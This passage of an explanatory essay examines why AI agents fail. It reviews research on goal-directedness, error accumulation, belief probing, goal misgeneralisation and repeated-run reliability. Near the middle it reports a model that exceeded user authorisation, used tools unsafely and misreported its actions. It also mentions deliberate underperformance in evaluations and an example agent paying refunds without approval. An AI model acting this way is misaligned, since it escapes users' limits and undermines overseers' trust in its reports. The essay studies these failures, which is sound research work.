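All three scores are averages. The random score is what an agent would get by acting at random, and the predicted score is the best that an agent with the same relevant abilities could get. A GD of 1 means the agent performs as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. A GD of 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse. A value above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the agent's abilities.

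The tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the simplest task, Information Gathering, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The matching subtask asks only for the height of one block. To predict the tower height, a program does the following:

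1. It takes a set of blocks that the agent received in the full task.
2. For each block, it randomly draws one of the errors the agent made in the subtask and adds it to the block's true height.
3. It picks the two blocks that look tallest on these estimates and records the true height of the tower they would make.
4. It also records the height of a tower made from two randomly chosen blocks.
5. It repeats this 10,000 times and averages the results.

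Suppose an agent receives five blocks. A random tower averages 15 cm and a perfect one 17.5 cm, because the tallest of five such blocks averages 9.17 cm and the second tallest 8.33 cm. The program, using this agent's measuring errors, predicts 17.2 cm. The agent's towers actually average 16.3 cm, so

GD = (16.3 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.59

The agent falls 1.2 cm short of perfection. Limited ability accounts for 0.3 cm of this, and unused ability for the other 0.9 cm. The agent would get about this result if, for instance, it carefully measured only three of the five blocks and stacked the taller two, which would average 16.25 cm.

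The estimate needs many runs. Tower heights would vary by nearly 2 cm from run to run, mostly because the blocks differ, so an average of 30 runs could easily be off by 0.6 cm. The true GD might then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Comparing each tower with the predicted tower for the same blocks removes much of this variation.

Everitt and colleagues built three harder tasks in the same way. In Cognitive Effort, the agent knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them all between two towers of nearly equal height. The subtasks are listing possible divisions, working out the tower heights for each and choosing the best. In Plan and Execute, the agent also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces its own and a 20% chance that an excerpt from Wikipedia interrupts it. In the Combined task, the agent also isn't given the heights, so it has to measure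 the blocks first.

### What the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small to be sure of.

Goal-directedness differed from success. On Plan and Execute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to full goal-directedness despite making mistakes, because they made about as many as their separately measured abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

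Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to show goal neglect in one run, when it measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then continued the task without taking them.

Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two only once, and built the best possible tower. An agent that is comparing blocks can ignore the short ones, which it couldn't do if it had to report their heights. Most models built worse towers than their measuring ability predicted, which is better evidence of unused ability than taking few measurements.

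The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all these tasks involve stacking blocks, and the researchers would want hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains before treating the measure as established.

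Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers stayed far below the predicted height. If the model had merely treated the task as unimportant, encouragement should have helped more, although this was one model on one task.

All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues left out the reasoning models they tried because those models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Finding the size of the shortfall in a current agent therefore requires a new measurement, which is fairly easy with their method.

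### What the comparison takes for granted

The prediction assumes that the agent can combine the parts. The program never forgets to measure a block, and it always stacks the two that look tallest. If a real agent doesn't know how to combine the parts, the method will count a missing ability as an unused one. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, but in the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

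A further check provides better evidence. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for each block's height in turn and then for the tower. The models usually did better than on the unguided task. They still had to choose blocks using their own estimates, so they were evidently able to use them. Everitt and colleagues designed the check to rule out conversation length as the cause of the worse results on the unguided task. It mostly did, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse when the conversation was long.

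The guided models did not have to decide how much measuring the task needed. An evaluator could count that decision as part of control or as a separate planning ability that the models lacked. JEV, the model that knew the relevant facts but chose wrongly from a long record, raised the same problem. An evaluator can't settle this from the score alone, and so has to specify in advance which abilities count as parts of the task.

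The method also assumes that the agent does its best on the subtasks. If it measures carelessly even when measuring is the whole task, the prediction will be too low and GD will be too high, so a GD near 1 doesn't establish that the agent used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that went on too long, often around 100 steps, which happened mainly with the weaker models. If the agent had lost track of its goal in some of those runs, excluding them would also have raised its score.

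### Execution with the plan supplied

In a task with several steps, a small drop in accuracy at each step can cause a large drop in accuracy on the whole task. Suppose each refund takes five steps and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it handles 90% of cases correctly. If its accuracy on each step falls to 90%, it handles only 59% correctly. The retailer would see nearly the same drop as before, but the cause would be a modest decline at every step.

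Testing the steps separately can tell these situations apart. If the agent now gets each step right only 90% of the time, the predicted success rate for the whole task is 59%, and there is no unused ability to look for. If it still gets each step right 98% of the time, the predicted rate is 90%, so an actual rate of 60% means that something goes wrong when the agent combines the steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same reasoning as a formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without error is pᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to s is

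H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the required success rate s at 50%, an agent that is 99% accurate on each step can complete a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete a task of 693. Reducing errors tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models fail at a constant rate. To test execution alone, they gave the model a plan and put all the knowledge it needed in the prompt. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

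The main experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The first turn is easier than the rest because the model adds its first number to zero, so it only has to look that number up. By turn 15, the total often has three digits. But Sinha and colleagues also tested lookup and addition separately and report much higher accuracy on each, so weak arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

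Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, both in these models and in smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

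Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When models received many words at once and had to report only the final total, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. Large models that answered without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not handle more than six.

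The models without reasoning come close to the definition of an executive failure. They had the plan and the facts and could do each operation, but failed to keep the sequence going. Sinha and colleagues describe long execution as a capability, which bigger models have more of. Both descriptions fit the scores. In the experiment with rewritten answers, however, the model had the same abilities whether its history was correct or not, so its errors when the history was incorrect were not due to a missing ability to look up or add.

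Similarly, if the refund agent pays one refund without approval, that payment stays in the conversation and may make another unapproved payment more likely. The engineer could test this by replacing the unapproved payment in the record with an approved one and continuing the run from there. If the later errors disappear, removing mistakes from the record may help more than telling the agent to check its work. In Sinha and colleagues' task, keeping only the most recent turns let models continue longer, while instructions to recheck earlier totals gave mixed results. The refund agent has to remember a rule from the start of the conversation, though, so its harness could not simply discard old messages.

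### Correct reasoning followed by another action

Sinha's models made mistakes in carrying out steps. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger failure, in which a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. The task was a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and some buttons give more on average than others. The agent has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

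A standard method called UCB scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the agent has tried less often. The agent then presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 problems of 50 presses each.

The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But 58% of its actions were greedy, meaning that it pressed the best button among those it had already tried, and only 21% were the presses its instructions called for. (It is unclear whether these are percentages of all actions or only of those that followed a correct calculation, and the paper's introduction gives the greedy figure as 64%. On any reading, greedy presses were far more common than correct ones.)

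Gemma's response is better evidence that an agent failed to act on what it knew than the refund agent's recital of the approval rule. The engineer asked the refund agent about the rule on a separate occasion, when it may have recalled the rule more easily than before the payment. Gemma made the correct calculation and took the wrong action in the same response. Pressing the button with the highest score takes almost no further ability, so a missing ability is unlikely to explain the error.

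Gemma's goal is harder to determine. The prompt also told it to maximise its total reward, and pressing the best known button is a reasonable way to get a reward now. It may have treated getting rewards as its real task and the algorithm as an exercise. Consistent with this, the model did almost as well as UCB when it started with one result from every button. It could choose well once it had the information, but tended not to use presses to get it. Everitt's models similarly stopped measuring too early.

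Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the study, had a cruder problem. After a history that repeated one action many times, it chose that action 96% of the time, whatever the reward, compared with 14% for the 27B model. If Schmied and colleagues had tested only the small model, they might have attributed its poor results to this habit. But the 27B model mostly lacked the habit and still explored too little.

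Training can reduce the failure. Gemma 2 2B tried more of the buttons after reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning, and it did about as well as UCB after training on examples of UCB's choices. We can't tell from these results whether the training taught the model something new or made it use what it already had. Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small family of models, and Schmied and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time.

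### The claim of comprehension without competence

Zhang (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from results like these. *Comprehension Without Competence* argues that language models can explain procedures they cannot reliably carry out, and that their architecture makes this unavoidable. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, but correctly described how to compare decimals when asked.

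Zhang offers three reasons. First, a model's representation of "9.11" mixes all the uses of it in the training text, including the date of the September 11 attacks, so it doesn't behave purely as a number. Second, the layers that would have to do arithmetic store patterns and cannot multiply exactly. Third, a model trained to predict the next piece of text learns descriptions of a procedure and examples of its results as separate, unconnected patterns.

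As evidence for the third reason, Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat 250 arithmetic problems, each written in three ways: as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts…"), as an equation, and as a sentence about a worker making parts. The model's internal representations of the instructions formed a separate group, while those of the equations and the sentences were closer together. Zhang concludes that the model stores knowledge of a procedure separately from the ability to carry it out.

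The difference between prose and symbols doesn't fully explain the grouping, because the sentences about the worker are prose too. But those sentences and the equations both contain the answer, while the instructions don't, and that alone could bring the sentences and equations closer together. Even if a model represents two kinds of text differently, it may use the same internal process to produce both. To show that the processes are separate, a researcher would have to interfere with one and find that the other still worked.

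The argument about multiplication is also limited. Zhang proves that a network made of straight-line pieces cannot exactly multiply numbers of arbitrary size. Nobody needs an agent to do that in a single step, and an agent can write out intermediate results or use a calculator. Zhang sets aside tools and explicit reasoning aids, which deployed agents have. Sinha's results with GPT-5 show that written reasoning can make a large difference on a task that a model otherwise fails within a few steps.

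In the example of 9.9 and 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the same two numbers correctly when it explained the method. It therefore had the capability in the sense used here, since it could do the comparison under some conditions. The example is good evidence that a model may fail to use a procedure it can both describe and carry out, but poor evidence that the model can't carry out the procedure.

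### Right moves on a wrong map

An agent can use its abilities fully and still fail because it is wrong about its situation, as the refund agent would be if it read $350 as $35. An engineer can ask the agent what it thinks the amount is, but its answer may differ from what guided its action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried instead to read an agent's beliefs from inside the model.

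Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids towards a goal. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from having no walls to being full mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text before every move. A program worked out which moves were on a shortest path, so the researchers could count each move as right or wrong.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that takes in some of the model's internal activations, along with the coordinates of a cell, and predicts whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying it to every cell produces a map. Arghal and colleagues treat this as the model's belief about the grid, and checked whether wrong moves would have been right if the map had been true. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of them would. The results varied considerably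 with the density of walls:

| Wall density | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. If so, mistakes that came from the agent misreading the grid would count as failures to use its abilities under a purely behavioural score such as Everitt's.

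The percentages need a chance baseline, which Arghal and colleagues don't give. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so an arbitrary move could be right on an unrelated map up to about half the time. In a full maze, usually only one move is right, so the figure would be nearer a quarter. The 88.4% in fairly open grids is well above either level, but the 37.4% in mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, is much closer to chance. Scoring the same moves on maps decoded from other grids would give a suitable baseline.

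The probe classified roughly 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% at best. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it often labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal and missed many walls. Some of these errors may come from the model's beliefs and others from the probe. If the probe misreads an accurate belief, it will produce a wrong map, and some wrong moves will match that map by accident.

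To check which kind of error dominates, we can compare how well the decoded map and the true grid predict the model's moves. If the decoded map matched the model's beliefs, it should predict the moves better than the true grid does. It predicted them slightly worse at every grid size. In the smallest grids, 90.1% of moves were right on the decoded map and 97.3% were right on the true grid. Most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid (86.6% in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest). So in small grids the model evidently had better information than the probe could recover.

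Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model is uncertain about positions and that a single map does not show this. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the share of moves that counted as right increased and was higher than on the true grid. But any move is more likely to qualify when more candidates are allowed, so this result also needs a chance baseline.

Even an accurate map might have no influence on what the model does. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They used pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different position, so that the correct move differed. Patching any one of the three layers they tested never changed the move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once always changed it.

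Replacing all layers worked only at the text of the grid and at the last position before the answer. The first replacement is much like showing the model another grid, and the second is much like replacing its decision, so these successes are limited evidence that the model uses the decoded map. The failure with single layers doesn't show that the map is irrelevant, because the model may hold the same information in many layers. The map's causal role remains open, as Arghal and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only one model, at low reasoning effort.

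The 57.9% figure therefore makes false belief a serious alternative to poor control as an explanation for mistakes in this task, but it doesn't show that false belief caused any particular one. The engineer can examine the refund agent's beliefs more simply by changing them. If the errors stop when the harness states the correct amount immediately before the payment, a false belief was probably involved, unless a reminder of similar length without the amount works equally well.

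### Using abilities towards another goal

In some of the grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This could be a failure to inhibit a habit, or a weak learned goal of collecting keys that competes with the stated goal.

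Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. It can happen because the same behaviour served both goals during training, so training did not distinguish between them. Two early papers on it, both from 2022, are *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, and *Goal Misgeneralisation* by Shah, Varma and colleagues. If nearly all of the refund agent's training cases were small refunds, the actions that closed a case quickly would usually have been the same ones that followed the retailer's policy. The agent's handling of large refunds would show which of the two goals it had learned to pursue.

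Everitt's measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so an agent fully directed at something else could score low. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measuring. An engineer could calculate GD again with a different score in the formula. If the refund agent gets 0.6 when the score is compliance with policy and 0.95 when it is the number of cases closed per hour, the second goal describes its behaviour better. The engineer should choose the alternative goal before looking at the results and test it on new cases, because some goal will nearly always fit a given set of actions afterwards.

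If the refund agent is pursuing speed, it should skip other slow steps besides approval but keep the quick ones. Lapses of control would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A system might also conceal its abilities by deliberately underperforming during an evaluation, although Arghal and colleagues describe the current evidence for such scheming as limited and hard to interpret.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

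A recent OpenAI decision shows how hard it is to separate these explanations from outside a company. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

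Jain also said that the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

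The model got better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within limits, so a general loss of capability is a poor explanation for this crossed pattern. But a single change could have produced both results, just as greater caution could raise the refund agent's score on large refunds and lower it on small ones. A model that is more willing to push through obstacles will finish more hard tasks and cross more boundaries. Jain also said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within scope.

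On Everitt's measure, such a model might score higher than its predecessor if the evaluator counted only finished tasks, but the same behaviour could lower its score if staying within the user's limits also counted. Whether the model was too goal-directed or not goal-directed enough depends on whether those limits were part of the goal.

The public reports don't say how often the model exceeded its authorisation, or whether it could have stated the limit correctly at the time. If it could, it may have neglected the limit or given more weight to finishing the task. Otherwise, it may have misread its permissions or lost track of them during a long task. The reports describe the model's inaccurate accounts of its work as deceptive, but don't explain how OpenAI distinguished deception from the model losing track of what it had done. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the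 cause of the regression. It would help to know whether the model also exceeded its authorisation in short tasks where the limit appeared immediately before the action, because forgetting or distraction would be an unlikely explanation there.

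## What repeated runs and step records show

How often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorisation matters for a diagnosis, because a model that breaks a limit on every run probably has a different problem from one that breaks it once in fifty. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may handle the same task differently each time. If the engineer sees the refund agent pay $350 without approval in a single run, they can't tell whether it does this regularly or only rarely.

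### Reach and consistency

If an agent attempts each task k times, an evaluator can count the tasks it completes at least once (often written pass@k) and the tasks it completes every time (pass^k). The first measure shows how far the agent's abilities reach, and the second shows how consistently it uses them. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

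chance of success in all k runs = pᵏ

The gap between the two measures is the share of tasks with mixed results. The two refund agents from the earlier example are both 60% correct. After three runs, the one that always gets the same cases right scores 60% on both measures, while the one with a 60% chance of getting each case right scores 94% on the first and 22% on the second.

Three runs are too few to show that an agent can't do a task. An agent that succeeds one time in three will fail three runs in a row with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. After three straight failures, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still 63%. Ten straight failures lower the limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to about 10%.

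A success can also be misleading. An agent that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question has an 88% chance of being right at least once in three runs, so reach is a good measure of ability only on tasks that are hard to complete by luck.

### Good and bad runs of the same task

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed repeated runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use software such as Gmail, online calendars and spreadsheets. Twenty-two models each tried 108 tasks three times, and a typical task took about 20 turns. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three recorded runs, 1,485 failed every time, 286 succeeded every time, and 515 had mixed results.

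Some of the 1,485 pairs probably belong with the mixed ones. Among the mixed pairs, 267 succeeded exactly once. If all of those had a true success rate of one in three, we would expect about 178 other pairs with that rate to have failed all three runs. At a true rate of one in ten, we would expect about 800.

The table shows Lee's results for six of the models, most of which now have successors.

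| Model | Average success | At least once in three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek have similar averages, but there were more tasks that DeepSeek solved at least once and fewer that it solved on every run. Each difference is only seven tasks, so it could be chance. Lee also notes that weaker models are less consistent on the tasks they can do. This is partly arithmetic, because a low success rate automatically looks like inconsistency. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five has a 49% chance of at least one success in three runs, but less than a 1% chance of three.

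Lee mainly asked what differs between the good and bad runs in the 515 mixed pairs. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being studied. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of distinct tools in either the run or the list. If the usual tools for a refund are an eligibility check, an approval request and a payment, an agent that checks eligibility, searches the web and pays has an adherence of 2/4, or 0.5.

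In the 488 mixed pairs that Lee could analyse this way, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference this large is associated with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. Lee also tracked the gap over the course of the runs, using a slightly smaller sample. The gap was small and not statistically significant through the first half, then grew from 0.012 at the halfway point to 0.015 after three quarters and 0.039 at the end.

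Lee also found that deviations cluster. An agent's next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list after a call to an unlisted tool than after a call to a listed one. Lee concludes that capable agents fail because they gradually drift from the usual path, with each deviation making the next more likely.

### Whether the deviations cause the failures

The causal claim depends on both runs using the same model and task, so that only random sampling differs. This rules out differences between models or tasks as explanations. But the random draws also determine everything else in a run. If the agent misreads a file, that mistake could both make it fail and lead it to look for unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both adherence and success.

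Late deviation may also be a consequence of failure. In Lee's worked example, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone in a software project, and the three usual tools were for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The successful run took six steps. The failed run began with the same five steps, then fetched a web page in the wrong format and made 32 more unusual calls without writing the file. Writing the file and declaring the task finished both come at the end of the task, so a run that fails for any reason is likely to miss those steps. More than half of the final gap in adherence appeared in the last quarter of the runs, which is what we would expect if failing runs don't reach the finishing steps.

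The small gap in the first half doesn't rule out early mistakes either. The 95% interval at the halfway point runs from −0.002 to 0.026, so it includes the gap that Lee found at three quarters. Adherence also depends only on the names of the tools. If the refund agent uses the right tool in its first step but looks up the wrong customer's order, its adherence won't fall until the mistake affects which tools it uses.

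Deviations may also cluster because some parts of a task need several calls to the same tool. An agent that reads five web pages in a row makes five similar calls, whether or not it has lost track of the task. The clustering effect was nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that stuck least to the usual tools, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody restarted any runs to test this. The estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes that the new run would stick to the usual tools as closely as a successful one, which is not guaranteed. The average success rate across the mixed pairs was 49.4%, so an ordinary restart might gain only 4 or 5 points. To test the effect, Lee proposes copying a run at the three-quarter mark, letting one copy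 continue and steering the other back to the usual tools.

Even if deviation causes failure, mixed results don't show that an agent has more ability than the task requires. A high jumper who clears two metres on one attempt in three is jumping near their limit. In the test models that use log-odds, success is most uncertain when ability and difficulty are about equal. Lee concludes that better models alone won't make agents reliable, but the stronger models in the table were more consistent.

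An engineer can look at where the failed runs go wrong. If the refund agent fails a third of its runs, always when it has to convert a foreign currency, its ability to do the conversion is probably borderline. If its errors are scattered over steps that it handles almost perfectly when given each one separately, a lapse of control is more likely.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split 600 programming, arithmetic and writing tasks into pieces and ran each task ten times. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt.

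On average, the 15 models scored 39% lower when the pieces came one at a time than when the whole task came in one message. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces at once as a list. Scores fell even though the longer conversations gave the models extra chances, since each conversation ended in success as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

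Laban and Hayashi split the loss into aptitude, which is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a task, and unreliability, which is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% in the conversations, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mainly became less consistent and lost little ability.

This conclusion depends partly on the measures. Four of the six kinds of task are scored pass or fail. With ten runs of such a task, anything from two to eight successes gives a score of 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If a model's chance of success on a task drops from 95% to 60%, its expected aptitude stays near 100, while its expected unreliability rises from about 12 to 96. Either a general loss of ability or a loss of control could cause that drop.

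In another, more informative experiment, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, and GPT-4o scored 77%, up from 59% without the repetition. It scored 91% when it received the same information as a list with no earlier conversation. The final message was complete in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have hurt performance. Laban and Hayashi found that the models answered too early, guessed the missing details and then relied too much on their own wrong answers. Sinha's models had a similar problem when their earlier mistakes stayed in their context.

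Training offers further evidence that the models already had the ability. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers largely closed the gap by training five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on their own answers to tasks given in full in a single message. Because the models learned only from their own answers, the training probably didn't teach them to program or do arithmetic. It may have taught them to wait until they had all the details, which could count as control or as a conversational skill.

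Newer models still do worse when a task arrives over several turns, though not in every case. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average loss of 36 percentage points across eight models, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks in every multi-turn condition. The models also did worse when the user proposed a change to the task and then rejected it. The loss was about 8 points whether this happened over several turns or in a single message, so forgetting over a long conversation can't be the main reason. The models seem to have had trouble working out which version of the task still applied.

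The split between aptitude and unreliability works better when scores can take many values. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied it to question answering, with partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Spreading the question over several turns lowered aptitude and left unreliability unchanged when models answered from memory. When software looked up documents for them, the same change sharply raised unreliability while aptitude held steady. This second pattern gives an engineer reason to check the document search as well as the model.

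### Bias and variance in an agent's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

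On a single pass-or-fail task, this share equals the success rate. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent with success rate p has an average squared error of 1 − p, a bias² of (1 − p)², and a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance share is p. The share is more informative when we add up the errors over many tasks. Of the two refund agents that are 60% correct, the one that always fails the same cases has a variance share of 0, and the one that fails at random has a share of 60%.

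Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The variance share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers had a higher variance share but were about as accurate.

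*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that the questions themselves could cause this difference. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. Longer answers would then vary more even if long reasoning did nothing to disrupt the model's control.

As Qwen3 models got larger, the variance share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, bias shrank faster than variance. They suggest that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it over a long sequence. This comes close to a claim about control, but small errors accumulating across steps could produce the same result.

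A large variance share doesn't by itself indicate a failure of control. A model that knows nothing about a question and picks one of four answers at random gets half of its squared error from variance. A serving fault that affects only some sessions would also add variance. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

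A large bias share does not indicate a different goal either. A model with a consistent misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, and so may one that always misreads the same record. Some failures of control are also consistent. In Ye's experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually returned to the same broken group of tools, which would count as bias. Hägele and colleagues' results support the claim that errors on longer tasks vary more from run to run. They conclude more broadly than those results support that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

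The variance share can still help in choosing a repair. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged. If the refund agent's errors are mostly variance, the retailer could have it assess each case three times and take the majority decision before paying a refund. This won't help if the agent makes the same error every time, because all three assessments will be wrong.

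### What labelled records add

Scores from repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary, and a trajectory, the full record of a run's steps, can show where the run went wrong. Researchers have built lists of failure types so that different people can describe these records in the same way. One widely used list is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems of several agents working together. They built it from 150 records and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result (*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, 2026). The expert annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled a larger set of 1,642 records (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026).

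Specific failure labels are harder to agree on than broad ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators' labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific ones, on a scale where 1 means identical labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language-model judges could assign different specific causes to the same failure even when they had the same information.

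Agreement among annotators can also come from the labeling procedure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts identified the agent and step responsible for each failure, then discussed the cases they were unsure about until they agreed. The resulting labels are usable, but they don't show how uncertain the experts were.

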